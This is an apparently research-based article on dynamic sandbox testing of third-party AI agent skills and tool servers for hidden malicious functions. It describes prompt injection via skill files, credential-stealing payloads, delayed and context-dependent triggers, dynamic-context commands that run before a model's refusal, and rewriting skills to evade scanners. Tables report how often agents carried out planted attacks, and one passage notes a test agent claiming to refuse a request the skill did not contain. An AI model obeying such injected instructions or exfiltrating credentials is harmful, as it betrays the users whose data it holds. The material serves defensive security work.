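# Dynamic analysis of third-party AI agent code for hidden malicious functions

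## Third-party agent code and what reading it can miss

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by using tools to open files, run commands, search the web or send messages. Users extend their agents with code and instructions from other people, often strangers, some of whom hide harmful functions in these extensions. Dynamic analysis looks for such functions by running the extension. A tester installs it in a sandbox (an isolated environment without real data), gives an agent a task that requires it, and records what happens. Static analysis, which is more common, means judging the extension by reading its files. The reader may be a person, a program that searches for suspicious patterns, or another language model.

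Reading third-party agent code takes little effort and catches many malicious functions. It misses others for reasons that more careful reading would only partly fix, and those reasons determine what a dynamic test has to do.

### Skills and tool servers

A skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and other files that gives an agent a new ability. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, created the format and describes it in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). The folder must contain a file named SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in plain language. At start-up, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill. When a request seems to match, it reads the rest of SKILL.md, and it opens other documents only if the task requires them. Anthropic's PDF skill, for instance, keeps its instructions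 for filling in forms in a separate file. The agent can also run a script from the folder without reading it first, so the code may run without the user or the model ever having read it.

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one marketplace listed more than 40,000 skills within months of the skill format becoming an open standard in December 2025. The great majority were unvetted skills contributed by volunteers.

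The other common kind of extension is the tool server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers such tools. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application containing the agent is the host, and it opens a separate client for each server. A server can run on the user's own machine or somewhere on the internet. The language model, not the user, picks which tool to call, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls this "model-controlled". The host keeps the full conversation and passes each server only the context that server needs. Skills have no comparable separation, since their text goes straight into the agent's working context.

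Both are dangerous because they act with the agent's authority. An agent on a developer's machine may have access to local files, stored credentials, the command line and outside services. A skill's scripts run with the same privileges, as Ji and colleagues point out, and the agent treats the text of a loaded skill as trusted instructions. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, observes that a malicious skill can therefore work through the agent's files, shell and credential managers without any conventional exploit.

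Local MCP servers are in much the same position. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that they run with the client's privileges, and recommends, but does not require, that clients run them in a sandbox with few privileges. It does require clients that offer one-click installation to show the user the exact start-up command. This offers some protection, but the command reveals little about what the program will do once running. A remote server cannot directly access the user's files, but it receives whatever the agent sends it, and the agent reads whatever it returns.

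An attacker can put the payload, the part of the extension that does the harm, into executable code (code injection) or into natural-language instructions that the agent carries out with its own tools (prompt injection). An attacker can also combine the two. For example, a sentence in SKILL.md can direct the agent to a script that sends data out. Google Cloud notes that instruction files for coding agents matter for security even when they contain no exploit code. Reviewing these extensions differs from scanning ordinary software because part of the program is prose, which a language model may interpret differently than the reviewer does.

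### What makes a function malicious

In early 2026, the security firm Koi audited ClawHub, a public marketplace of skills for the self-hosted assistant OpenClaw (Koi, 2026). One skill, a weather tool, read OpenClaw's configuration file, where users keep credentials, and posted the contents to an outside address. The tool did not need to do this to provide a forecast. For testing purposes, a malicious function is an effect that the extension's author intends and that the advertised task does not need.

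Malicious code differs from vulnerable code in its author's intent. A careless author may write an MCP server that a hostile web page can reach from the user's browser, or one with a bug that deletes a folder. Such flaws can do as much harm as a deliberate attack, but they are vulnerabilities, and the remedy is to fix the code, not ban its author. Recordings of accidental and deliberate harm might look identical. Testers cannot observe intent, so they infer it from the gap between what the extension is supposed to do and what it does. That inference is easy for the weather tool but would be much less certain for a backup skill that uploaded an extra folder.

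Ji and colleagues define skill malware by two conditions. An agent that faithfully follows the skill must produce effects the attacker intended, even if the files look harmless before the agent uses them, and the skill's own contents must cause those effects without relying on an already compromised agent. The second condition does not clearly cover skills that download their payload from elsewhere. But Ji and colleagues cite such skills as a leading example of the threat, so the instruction to download presumably counts as part of the skill's own contents.

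### Two measures of a detector

*Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) tested a dynamic detector on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills. The detector flagged 44 of the malicious skills (a recall of 88 percent) and 4 of the harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 8 percent). A static scanner that relied on a language model's judgement had a higher recall, 98 percent, but it also flagged 45 of the 50 harmless skills, so its results were close to what it would have got by flagging every skill.

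The share of a marketplace's alarms that are correct depends on how common malware is, as well as on these two rates. Suppose that 80 of every 1,000 skills are malicious, which is close to the share Koi eventually found on ClawHub. At the rates Lan and Xiao measured, the dynamic detector would flag about 70 of the malicious skills and about 74 of the 920 harmless ones, so slightly more than half of its alarms would be false. The rates are also rough, because each group had only 50 skills and a single skill changes a rate by two percentage points.

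### Payloads that are disguised or missing

Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign that the firm named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers, automatic updaters and similar tools, with professional-looking documentation. The harmful program was outside the skill's folder, and a section headed "Prerequisites" contained instructions to install it first as a helper program. On Windows it was a trojan inside a password-protected archive, which automated antivirus scanners cannot look into. On macOS the instructions led through a chain of downloaded scripts to Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month and which collects saved passwords, browser data, login keys for other machines and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

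By 16 February 2026 the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Koi's count of malicious ones had more than doubled to 824, though their share had fallen from about 12 percent to just under 8. Koi sells protection against this kind of attack, but other firms also found malicious skills. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal, reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills detected within a few days. Unit 42 cites an estimate by the security firm Bitdefender that about 17 percent of the skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks carried malicious payloads. The firms may have examined different skills, so their percentages are not strictly comparable.

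ClawHavoc is weaker evidence against reading code than it may appear. The suspicious request was visible, and a wary reader would have balked at installing a stranger's program from a locked archive. But a reader could not tell from the skill's files what that program did. To find out, Koi had to follow the macOS chain to its end and download the final file. Even then, the analysts found only 17 readable strings in 521 kilobytes, because the program decrypts the rest when it runs.

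Disguise is a harder problem for automated scanners. Ji and colleagues surveyed nine scanners for skills. Most match the files against fixed patterns, have a language model judge the text, or do both. This can work very well against malware in its original form. On one collection of real malicious skills, the best static scanner flagged 99 percent. But when Ji and colleagues changed the appearance of 1,613 malicious skills from ClawHub while preserving their harmful behaviour, more than 90 percent of the altered skills passed each of the eight scanners they tested. A high score on known malware is thus a poor guide to how well a scanner will detect malware written by someone who has studied it. Any malware author can study the scanners in the survey because they are open source.

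Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* describes a campaign that has run since July, in which one of the fake skills was still available on the marketplace skills.sh after passing three security scans. Code can also be harmless when someone reads it and become malicious afterward. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes cloned skills to which attackers later added malicious code. Users of a remote MCP server normally can't read its code at all, because it runs on someone else's machine.

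### Payloads that wait for a trigger

Two of the six malicious skills that Koi found outside the ClawHavoc campaign offered searches of Polymarket, a prediction market, and appeared to work properly. About 180 lines into the working code, the search function also fetched a command from an attacker's server and ran it, which gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The trigger, the condition that must hold before a payload runs, was an ordinary search, so installing the skill did not run the command. According to Koi, the attacker expected reviewers to concentrate on installation steps and obvious entry points.

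That payload was a single line of readable code, and a reviewer who read the whole file carefully would have caught it. Other triggers are harder to find by reading. Lan and Xiao note that the same skill may behave differently from one user request to the next, and that the harm may emerge only over several steps, each of which may look harmless by itself. In conventional code, by contrast, a reviewer can at least see the condition and try to work out whether it will ever hold on a user's machine.

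A reviewer can read every prose instruction in a skill's folder and still not know which ones an agent will act on. Agents load skills in stages, so an instruction in a secondary file has an effect only if the agent opens that file. Whether it does depends on the user's request, the wording of the surrounding files and the model in use.

### Harm that depends on the surroundings

In some cases, whether the files do harm depends on the machine they run on. Lan and Xiao give the example of a skill that organises a user's files. One of its resources contains a rule that selects files ending in .json and sends them off for review. JSON is a common format for structured data, and in many folders these files hold nothing more sensitive than display settings, but some programs store login credentials in a file called auth.json. The skill sends out the user's credentials if the machine has such a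 file; otherwise it tidies the folder and gives away little of value.

A pattern-matching scanner has little to detect here, because the rule can be written without the usual warning signs, such as the term "api_key" or the name of a data-transfer command. A language model that reads the skill may see organising files and reviewing matches as routine file management.

Rejecting every skill that sends a user's files anywhere would stop the file organiser, but it would also stop backup tools, mail assistants and document converters, which send files out because their users want them to. A reviewer this strict would move closer to the error rate of the scanner that flagged nine in ten harmless skills. To judge the organiser's rule fairly, a reviewer must know which files it will match and where they will go, and which files it matches depends on the machine, not the skill. Lan and Xiao therefore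 create a folder containing an auth.json, let an agent run the organiser there, and check whether the file is sent out.

In a March 2026 blog post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project argued that risk is a property of the whole session rather than of any single server, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. One server might read private documents and another might post text to the web. Each is reasonable alone, but an agent that has both can leak the documents. A reviewer who reads either server's code cannot tell which other servers a user will install with it.

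## Running the code in a sandbox and recording what it does

A dynamic test records what an extension did on one machine, with one agent and one task. Each monitoring instrument covers a single boundary, such as the exchange between the agent and its model or the traffic between programs and the disk, and misses whatever happens elsewhere. Testers therefore combine several instruments, and they need to know what they still miss.

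### One run from start to finish

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete run. The system starts a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system, from a stored disk image. It never alters the image, so every run begins from the same state. Many other testers use a Docker container, which shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. Code that exploits a flaw in that kernel could escape from a container, but a microVM adds another barrier.

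The tester then needs to make the empty machine look as if someone uses it. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), which uses a sandbox to confirm the findings of a static analyser, describes a synthetic home directory with project files and credentials that do not work. Each fake credential has a value that occurs in only one run, so if that value appears in outgoing traffic, the tester knows which skill and which run it came from.

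The next step is to install the skill. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) copy the skill into the directory where Claude looks for skills and run its commands as a user without administrator rights. The sandbox also needs a test agent to act on the instructions in SKILL.md. The agent's task should read like a normal request. For a skill that may steal login keys, *From Instructions to Exploits* suggests a legitimate job on a private code repository, with a fake key where a real one would normally be stored.

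AgentSpy starts recording after the last preparation step and stops before the system copies out the results, which keeps the installation of supporting software out of the record. A tester who adopts this order has to treat the skill's own installer as part of the run. Otherwise, a payload that fires during installation will finish before recording starts.

The run ends when the agent finishes or reaches the time limit. Truong-Le and colleagues allow 300 seconds, and Ji and colleagues allow 900. AgentSpy collects its records even after a crash or a timeout, since an unfinished run may still contain the harmful step. Truong-Le and colleagues also compare the user's home directory and two temporary folders before and after the run. This comparison finds lasting changes, whichever program made them, but it misses files that the skill only read or that it created and then deleted. It can therefore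 miss credential theft, which only requires reading a file.

Finally, the tester copies the records out and destroys the machine. Bühler and colleagues keep their analysis program outside the sandbox, so they can apply new rules to old records without running the agent again. The procedure also works in bulk. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 4,287 suspect skills in Docker containers that held fake keys, and recorded system calls, file activity and network traffic.

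### Agent messages and tool calls

The easiest record to obtain is the agent's own log, which lists the model's messages, the tools it called and the results. It is also the best guide to why something happened, such as the model running a script after reading a certain instruction. But the log records nothing smaller than a tool call, so it doesn't show what a script does while it runs. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a doctored skill for checking citations, in which one added line tells the agent to refresh a cache by running a script. The agent's log has a single entry showing that the script ran and finished without error. The system-level record shows a program opening the user's private login key and then connecting to an outside server.

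An attack can also leave no trace in a log of model messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a feature called dynamic context, which lets a skill file include shell commands whose output becomes part of the skill's text. For example, a skill that summarises code changes can use it to fetch the latest ones. Claude Code runs these commands before the model sees any of the text.

Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) shows how an attacker could use this. The researchers started with Clawsights, a real skill that offered Claude Code users a leaderboard and uploaded their GitHub access tokens. When the upload was written as an ordinary instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the theft and refused. When the researchers moved the commands into dynamic context, Claude Code ran them before the model replied that it would not execute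 the skill. A tester who saw only the model's messages would have recorded a successful refusal. Organisations can disable dynamic context in their managed settings, but a sandbox should leave it on if the users it represents do.

A test agent may also report that it refused a request to send credentials when the skill contained no such request. Truong-Le and colleagues therefore separate the agent's statements from actions in the system, network or file records, and check whether the reported request appears in the skill's files.

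### Wrappers inside a process

A tester can also place a recorder inside the program under test. In Python, for instance, the tester can replace the standard function for opening files with a wrapper that records the file's name and then opens it as usual. Wrappers can access data before the program compresses or encrypts it, but they cover only the process that contains them. If that process starts another program (a child process), the child normally begins with the original functions.

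*Skill Sandbox*, a security audit by the marketplace ClawHub, describes a published tool that had this problem. The tool was supposed to vet other skills by monitoring their use of files, the network, environment variables and child processes. But it ran each skill as a child process and never applied its monitoring wrappers there. Its options for restricting the skill and monitoring the network also had no effect. It could therefore report a skill as safe without having recorded any of its activity, and the audit warns users not to trust such a report. The tool was not malware, and all 66 antivirus engines that examined it passed it as clean, even though it did not work.

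Testers can guard against this kind of failure with a trial run of a harmless program that starts a child process. The child opens a known file and contacts a known server, and the testers check that both events appear in the record.

### System calls

A program makes a system call when it needs the kernel to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. Recording these calls covers child processes and programs written in any language. The Linux tool strace follows a program and lists its calls. A newer method, eBPF, loads small programs into the kernel that record calls as they occur, without any change to the agent. The slowdown is modest. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 2.9 percent, and *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports at most 8 percent.

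Bühler and colleagues tested this layer with five skills that carried malicious scripts, running each five times. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs, and fixed rules about system calls caught 14 of those. The rules raised no alerts in the other 7 runs or in 25 control runs. All four missed attacks came from one backdoor, which added an attacker's address to the project's settings for Git, a program that stores versions of code. No rule applied because the agent was allowed to write to that folder and never sent anything to the new address. Comparing the folder before and after the run would have revealed the changed file.

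These recorders run inside the same microVM as the code they monitor, so a payload that gained administrator rights might be able to switch them off. This is a good reason to give the test agent an ordinary user account.

System calls are also numerous, and it is hard to infer purpose from them. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, a single attack produced 521 events, which AgentSight merged into 37. Judged by system calls alone, an agent that writes a data-analysis script looks much like one that writes a malicious script. To add context, AgentSight links each event to a model response using the process tree, the time between the two (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds) and any file names or commands they share.

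AgentSight records only the agent and its descendants to limit the volume of data. Bao and colleagues describe an attack that avoids this filter. A compromised agent adds an entry to the system's job schedule, and up to an hour later the scheduler, which is not the agent's descendant, opens a connection that gives the attacker control of the machine. AgentLoupe labels the file when the agent writes it, and any process that later opens or runs the file inherits the label. In a disposable sandbox, testers can record every process because little else is running. But a five-minute test would usually end before the job started, leaving only the new schedule entry as evidence. A comparison limited to the home directory and temporary folders could miss that entry too, because Linux normally keeps job schedules elsewhere.

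### File access

FUSE, a Linux facility, lets a program chosen by the tester decide what to return when a file is requested. Ji and colleagues use it to pass the skill's own files through unchanged, return a marker in place of the contents of sensitive files such as login keys, and make most other files appear not to exist. The markers make taint tracking possible, but replacing and hiding files also alters the run. A skill that checks whether a key has the right format might detect that something is wrong, and one that needs a hidden file may fail.

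A simpler option is inotify, which notifies a program of events affecting a file or directory. Monitoring a directory also covers the files in it (Linux man-pages, *inotify(7)*). However, *Re: Things I wish I'd known about Inotify* (Kara, 2014) quotes a draft of the manual warning that inotify does not identify the user or process behind an event. The file may also have been renamed or deleted by the time the monitor handles the notification. A tester who sees only that something read a key can't tell whether it was the skill or the agent's own start-up routine. Inotify therefore works best as an alarm on a decoy that no legitimate program has any reason to open.

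### Network traffic

Network capture, with a tool such as tcpdump, records the data that enters and leaves the sandbox. It shows the server addresses, the time and size of each transfer, and often the server names that programs looked up. It doesn't normally show which process was responsible, so testers match it against the system calls. Most web traffic now uses TLS encryption, which hides the contents. The destination alone may not show whether a transfer is malicious, because the same file-sharing service can receive both stolen keys and legitimate backups.

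An intercepting proxy between the sandbox and the internet can expose the contents of encrypted traffic. The proxy impersonates each outside server, decrypts the traffic, records it and encrypts it again before passing it on. This works only if the programs in the sandbox accept the proxy's certificate, and some accept only a particular certificate and will not connect through the proxy.

The other way is to read the data before encryption. Zheng and colleagues, and Bao and colleagues, attach eBPF probes to the functions that common encryption libraries use to send and receive data. Without any changes to the agent, the probes capture outgoing text just before encryption and incoming text just after decryption. AgentLoupe caps each captured record at about 128 kilobytes, so a large upload may be incomplete. The probes also miss traffic from a program that brings its own encryption library,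 unless the tester finds the right place to attach them. Neither method reveals data that the payload has already encrypted itself. Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the traffic encrypted and tracking sensitive data through files and processes up to the connection.

For a remote MCP server, network traffic and tool calls are nearly all a tester can record.

### The file organiser at every layer

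The file-organising skill that sends off a user's .json files shows how the layers work together. The trace below is invented for illustration. The test folder contains photos, invoices, a settings.json with display preferences and an auth.json with a fake access token. The user asks the agent to tidy the folder. The skill's script, organise.py, moves the photos and invoices, then starts a second script, send_review.py, to send the .json files away.

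| Layer | Constructed record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent messages and tool calls | The agent loads the skill and runs organise.py, which reports "16 files organised" | The second script and the transfer |
| Wrapper on file opening in organise.py | organise.py opens its list of rules | Everything send_review.py does |
| System calls | Process 412 (organise.py) starts process 418 (send_review.py); 418 opens settings.json and auth.json, then connects to 203.0.113.20 | The readable contents of the transfer |
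| FUSE | Process 418 asks for auth.json and receives the fake token | What happens to the token next |
| inotify on auth.json | Open, read and close events | The process responsible |
| Network capture | A lookup of "review.example", then an encrypted connection with 3 kilobytes going out | The contents and the process |
| Probe on the encryption library | Process 418 sends both .json files, including the fake token | Any data encrypted before this point |
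| Comparison before and after | Photos and invoices in new subfolders; both .json files unchanged | The reading and the sending |

A tester who had only the first and last rows would see a script that worked and a tidy folder. The process number 418 connects three of the other records, and the timestamps connect the rest. Together, the records show that the fake token left the machine, but not whether the user would have wanted the files reviewed. That depends on what the skill's users were told.

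### Letting the harm finish or stopping it early

A tester has to decide whether to let the organiser's transfer succeed. Bühler and colleagues let attacks finish inside the isolated machine. An ordinary agent sandbox blocks a forbidden action and reports the failure to the agent, so any later step that depends on the action never happens. If a payload downloads a program and then runs it, blocking the download prevents the tester from recording what the program does.

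Truong-Le and colleagues stop earlier. They prompt the test agent to treat the skill's files as untrusted, skip anything that would steal data or run unknown remote code, and note what it skipped and why. When they added the records of these runs to the skills' text, their language-model reviewer caught 63 of 80 malicious skills instead of 54, and its false alarms fell from 21 to 5 out of 60 harmless skills.

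Warning the test agent can make it behave differently from a user's agent, which receives no such warning and may follow an instruction that the test agent skips. When the test agent skips a step, the evidence is mostly the instruction itself, which static analysis could also have found. The approach suits testers who can't risk a live attack, but it loses some of the main advantage of running the code.

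Letting an attack finish is risky because a sandbox with an open internet connection could be used against other people's machines, and the attacker may notice the test. Ji and colleagues allow direct connections but never expose real secrets. They also found that some payloads silently did nothing when the attacker's server was offline.

A reasonable compromise is to redirect the skill's traffic to a fake server that accepts whatever arrives. Datadog did a simple version of this when it changed the Clawsights upload address to a domain it controlled. A fake server is enough to confirm data theft, but it helps less with a payload that downloads its harmful code, because the server can't supply a program the tester has never obtained.

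### Older methods and a commercial version

Malware analysts developed most of this procedure long before skills existed. They run suspicious files on disposable machines with decoy credentials and fake network services. Ji and colleagues argue that agent security needs a shared environment modeled on Cuckoo, a well-known malware sandbox. The main addition for skills is a test agent to run them, whereas an analyst can start conventional malware directly.

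Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues used system calls to detect attacks in an earlier paper, *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They reasoned that code is unlikely to do damage until it runs, and that running programs do damage through system calls. They used strace to record more than 1.5 million calls from sendmail, a mail-delivery program, while it handled 112 test messages. They then noted which calls followed which within a short window. A window of six gave a table of only about 1,500 entries. For other common programs, about 5 to 32 percent of call patterns were missing from this table, which clearly distinguished them from sendmail. The method also detected several known attacks.

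Forrest and colleagues' method would transfer poorly to agents in its original form. It ignored the details of each call, so opening settings.json and opening auth.json would have counted as the same event. It also relied on sendmail behaving much the same way every time, which agents do not. When Bühler and colleagues ran an agent three times on each task, the runs with one model had an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Current tools therefore record which file or server each call concerns, and many look for specific forbidden actions instead of any departure from normal.

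The security company Permiso sells a service called SandyClaw that tests skills in a sandbox, and its *Introducing SandyClaw* presents the service as the first of its kind. According to Permiso, a customer uploads a skill, chooses a model and supplies a test prompt. SandyClaw then runs the skill with a live agent and records the model's actions, file and network activity, and attempts to read environment variables. Permiso says SandyClaw also decrypts outgoing traffic inside the sandbox and searches the results with four detection engines. The company claims that nothing the skill does goes unobserved, but this can apply only to what the skill does in response to the test prompt. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) reports an independent test in which SandyClaw flagged malicious skills that most other scanners had missed, but gave one of them a milder verdict after the researchers rewrote it using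 SandyClaw's feedback.

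## Choosing tasks and surroundings that make a hidden function run

If the task never leads the agent to the payload, the skill will look harmless even in a complete set of records. Before starting the sandbox, a tester has to decide which agent to use, what to ask it to do and what to put on the machine.

### Tasks that never reach the payload

*From Instructions to Exploits* describes a malicious skill for making PowerPoint presentations. It has separate instructions for creating a new presentation and for editing an existing one. Only the editing instructions lead to the payload, a "backup" script that uploads the finished file to a stranger's server. Running the script is their last step and is marked as mandatory. A tester who asks only for new slides will therefore not see the upload. Recording it requires a test folder that contains a presentation and a task that edits it, such as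 correcting a date.

Generic tasks miss most payloads of this kind. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a skill's files for possible misbehaviour and then writes tasks to provoke it. The system caught 96 and 95 percent of the malicious skills on two benchmarks. Without the reading step, running the skills on unguided tasks caught only 8 and 4 percent. Reading without running caught 80 and 84 percent. Nearly all these percentages are multiples of four, which suggests groups of about 25 malicious skills, so the unguided runs may have caught only two skills in one group and one in the other. The figures are rough, but the drop is far too large to be chance. Leaving out decoys matched to the suspected behaviour also lowered recall, but much less.

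Another option is to let the test agent explore. Truong-Le and colleagues give it the same prompt for every skill, asking for setup checks, dry runs and example workflows with dummy inputs. An agent with this prompt may try several of the skill's functions, whereas a single user request might need only one. But the agent chooses which functions to try, and Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill only once. They warn that another run might produce different evidence and that a clean run does not show that a skill is harmless.

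### Building a test around the skill

Runtime Skill Audit, Lan and Xiao's detector, creates a separate test for each skill, starting with a profile. A language model reads the skill and a static scanner's findings, then lists the agent tools that the skill might use or influence. It groups these tools based on OpenClaw's categories, which include running commands, handling files, searching the web, sending messages, scheduling jobs and using memory (the notes an agent keeps between sessions). The profile also records the skill's apparent purpose, the sensitive data it could reach and any known attack patterns that would fit, but it doesn't include a verdict on whether the skill is malicious.

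Profiling a skill's interfaces is easier than deciding from its code alone whether it is malicious. It is hard to tell from the file organiser's rule whether sending away .json files is theft, but much easier to tell that the skill reads files and can send them out, which is enough to design a test. A profile can still miss an interface if the skill later downloads the code that uses it.

The system then writes a task containing a plausible user request that doesn't mention security. For the file organiser, the request could be "tidy up my project folder". The task also specifies what must be in place before the run, such as files and folders. It sets a time limit and specifies whether the run needs a network connection, a browser or a home directory. If the risky part is a script, the task can include the command that starts it.

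Next, the system adds to the sandbox any files, mock credentials and memory that the suspected behaviour depends on. For example, a skill that misuses an agent's notes about earlier conversations may not do so in the sandbox if the agent there has no notes.

The test agent then carries out the request with only the target skill enabled. This keeps other skills' activity out of the trace, but it also means the test misses harm that arises only when a user combines two skills. Afterward, a language model examines the trace and checks, among other things, whether the run exercised the interface in question, because a run that didn't is poor evidence that the skill is safe.

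*SkillAudit* (2026) describes a narrower way to choose tests. A language model searches the skill for 21 risk patterns, and the system builds one runtime test for each finding. If the model finds nothing, the system skips the runtime test. This saves effort and can settle whether a suspicion was justified, but it can't discover a payload that the model missed. The model found 96 percent of the medium-severity risks and 97 percent of the high-severity risks planted in 29 skills, but it might do much worse on skills disguised to evade scanners, like those that Ji and colleagues made.

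### Repairing failed runs and faking missing services

Many runs fail because a file is missing, a script lacks permission to run, or the time limit is too short. A tester who treated these failures as harmless behaviour would approve any malicious skill that crashed.

In Runtime Skill Audit, a language model diagnoses the failure, applies a repair and runs the task again, within a fixed budget. It can choose from a short list of repairs:

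- rewrite the request or change the files prepared for it
- put the skill's scripts where the agent can find them, or make them executable
- allow more time
- switch to a different sandbox image
- turn on network access

It can also give up and keep the failed attempt. The list is short and explicit, so a person can check later what changed between attempts.

Repairs make the sandbox less like a user's machine. If a malicious script always fails because its author forgot to make it executable, the repaired run would show harm that no user would have suffered. This is acceptable if the tester wants to know what the author put in the skill, but it would mislead someone estimating how many users the skill had harmed.

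Some skills need things that a sandbox can't easily provide, such as an email account or a Mac. For these, Lan and Xiao install fake applications that imitate macOS commands and a command that works with Gmail. Each fake gives predictable responses and records how the skill tried to use it. The trace can therefore show a skill trying to forward a user's mail even though there is no mailbox.

However, a fake application's usefulness depends on its responses. A payload that searches an inbox for password-reset messages would stop early if the fake inbox contained none, so the tester would have to anticipate the search and supply one.

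Ji and colleagues examined why their detector missed some real-world malicious skills. In the largest group, the test agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it. Another group needed a live server, a key for an online service or an account that the testers had not set up, and a few skills ran past the time limit. Fake applications might have helped with some of the skills that lacked a service or account, and more time might have helped with those that ran past the limit, but neither would have helped with the largest group.

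### Results on 100 skills

Lan and Xiao took their 50 harmless skills from OpenClaw's public collection and built the 50 malicious ones from two research benchmarks. Twelve of the malicious skills stole data or credentials. Indirect prompt injection, misleading material planted in a code repository, and malicious installers accounted for eight each. The remaining 14 misused payment accounts, email or private files.

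Runtime Skill Audit classified 90 of the 100 skills correctly, with 88 percent recall and 8 percent false positives. The most accurate static tool, an OpenClaw scanner running without its language model, had 70 percent recall and 12 percent false positives. Lan and Xiao report its accuracy as 77 percent, but those rates work out to 79 percent, with 35 malicious and 44 harmless skills classified correctly. If the rates are correct, the dynamic test was 11 percentage points more accurate, rather than the 13 they report.

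Part of that lead came from a knowledge base that guides the profile, the choice of task and the reading of the trace. It contains descriptions of common attacks, checklists for judging evidence, and lessons from earlier runs, such as which triggers worked and which harmless actions had caused false alarms. Without it, the system missed three more malicious skills and raised four more false alarms, so recall fell from 88 to 82 percent and false positives rose from 8 to 16 percent.

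Without this help, Runtime Skill Audit raised eight false alarms, compared with six for the static scanner. Running the skills seems to have improved recall, but the system also needed guidance on how to interpret the results. It is unclear how well that guidance would transfer to new skills, because Lan and Xiao drew some of it from an initial run on ten skills and don't say whether those ten were among the 100 in the test. If they were, the test included skills that had already been used to develop the guidance.

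### Skills rewritten to evade scanners

Lan and Xiao also tested what happens when an attacker keeps revising a skill. They started with 20 malicious skills that used prompt injection, poisoned repositories or malicious installers. In each round, the simulated attacker produced four variants of each skill with the same harmful goal. Some variants described the harmful step in more routine language, while others moved it into a secondary file or split the telltale terms among several files. Static detectors scored the variants, and the one that best evaded them became the starting point for the next round.

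The OpenClaw scanner caught all 20 skills at first but none after one round of rewriting. Aguara, another static scanner, caught none after two rounds. Runtime Skill Audit caught 19 or 20 in every round, which also suggests that the rewritten skills were still malicious.

The result supports using dynamic analysis on code whose author has studied static scanners. It doesn't show that Runtime Skill Audit can withstand an attacker who has studied Runtime Skill Audit, because the attacker in this experiment never received its verdicts and so couldn't use them to select variants that avoided its tasks. An attacker with that feedback could keep the wording and change the trigger, for instance by moving the payload to a function that the generated tasks never used. The researchers who rewrote a skill using SandyClaw's feedback came closer to testing this.

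The 20 starting skills may also have been easier to detect than average. Both static scanners caught all 20 before any rewriting, but of the full set of 50 malicious skills, the OpenClaw scanner caught only 35 and Aguara only 32.

### Choosing the test agent

Even with the right task and surroundings, a payload will not run if the agent refuses to carry out the malicious instruction. Such refusals account for the largest group of malicious skills that Ji and colleagues missed. Their detector looks for effects on files, processes and the network, and their test agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, produced no such effects when it ignored a malicious instruction. A user with a less careful agent could still have been harmed by these skills.

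*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents differ, using 91 tasks in which a user makes an ordinary request and the installed skill contains an attack. Ten of the attacks came from unsafe skills with many downloads on ClawHub. The researchers made the other 81 by planting payloads in popular harmless skills. Fifty harmless tasks tested whether agents refuse legitimate work.

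Some models ran in two setups, with the same sandbox and method of judging. In the plain setup, the model had only a simple set of tools. In the other, it worked inside an agent framework, the software that manages a model's instructions, tools and permissions. The table gives the number of malicious tasks with each outcome. "Refused" means that the agent reached the attack and then declined, warned the user or made the attack harmless. "No sign" covers runs that never reached the trigger and runs that came closer but showed neither an attack nor a refusal.

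| Model | Setup | Attack succeeded | Refused | No sign | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain | 17 | 30 | 42 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku | Plain | 27 | 1 | 7 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Plain | 43 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 55 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
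| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 31 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Plain | 75 | 5 | 10 | 1 |

A successful attack in a sandbox is useful to a tester because it shows what the payload does. In the Claude Code framework, attacks succeeded more than twice as often with Claude Haiku as with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the plain setup with GPT-5.4-mini, more than half the malicious skills left no sign of an attack, so a tester might have approved them all. The framework roughly halved that number.

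The comparison between setups is less clear for Haiku because 56 of its plain runs were inconclusive. Zhuang and colleagues also tested two models in OpenClaw, but the runs were unstable and the researchers don't treat them as reliable evidence. The published counts for OpenClaw add up to 100 for each model, although there were only 91 malicious tasks. More generally, the researchers caution that their results can't establish whether the model, the framework or the surroundings caused a particular outcome.

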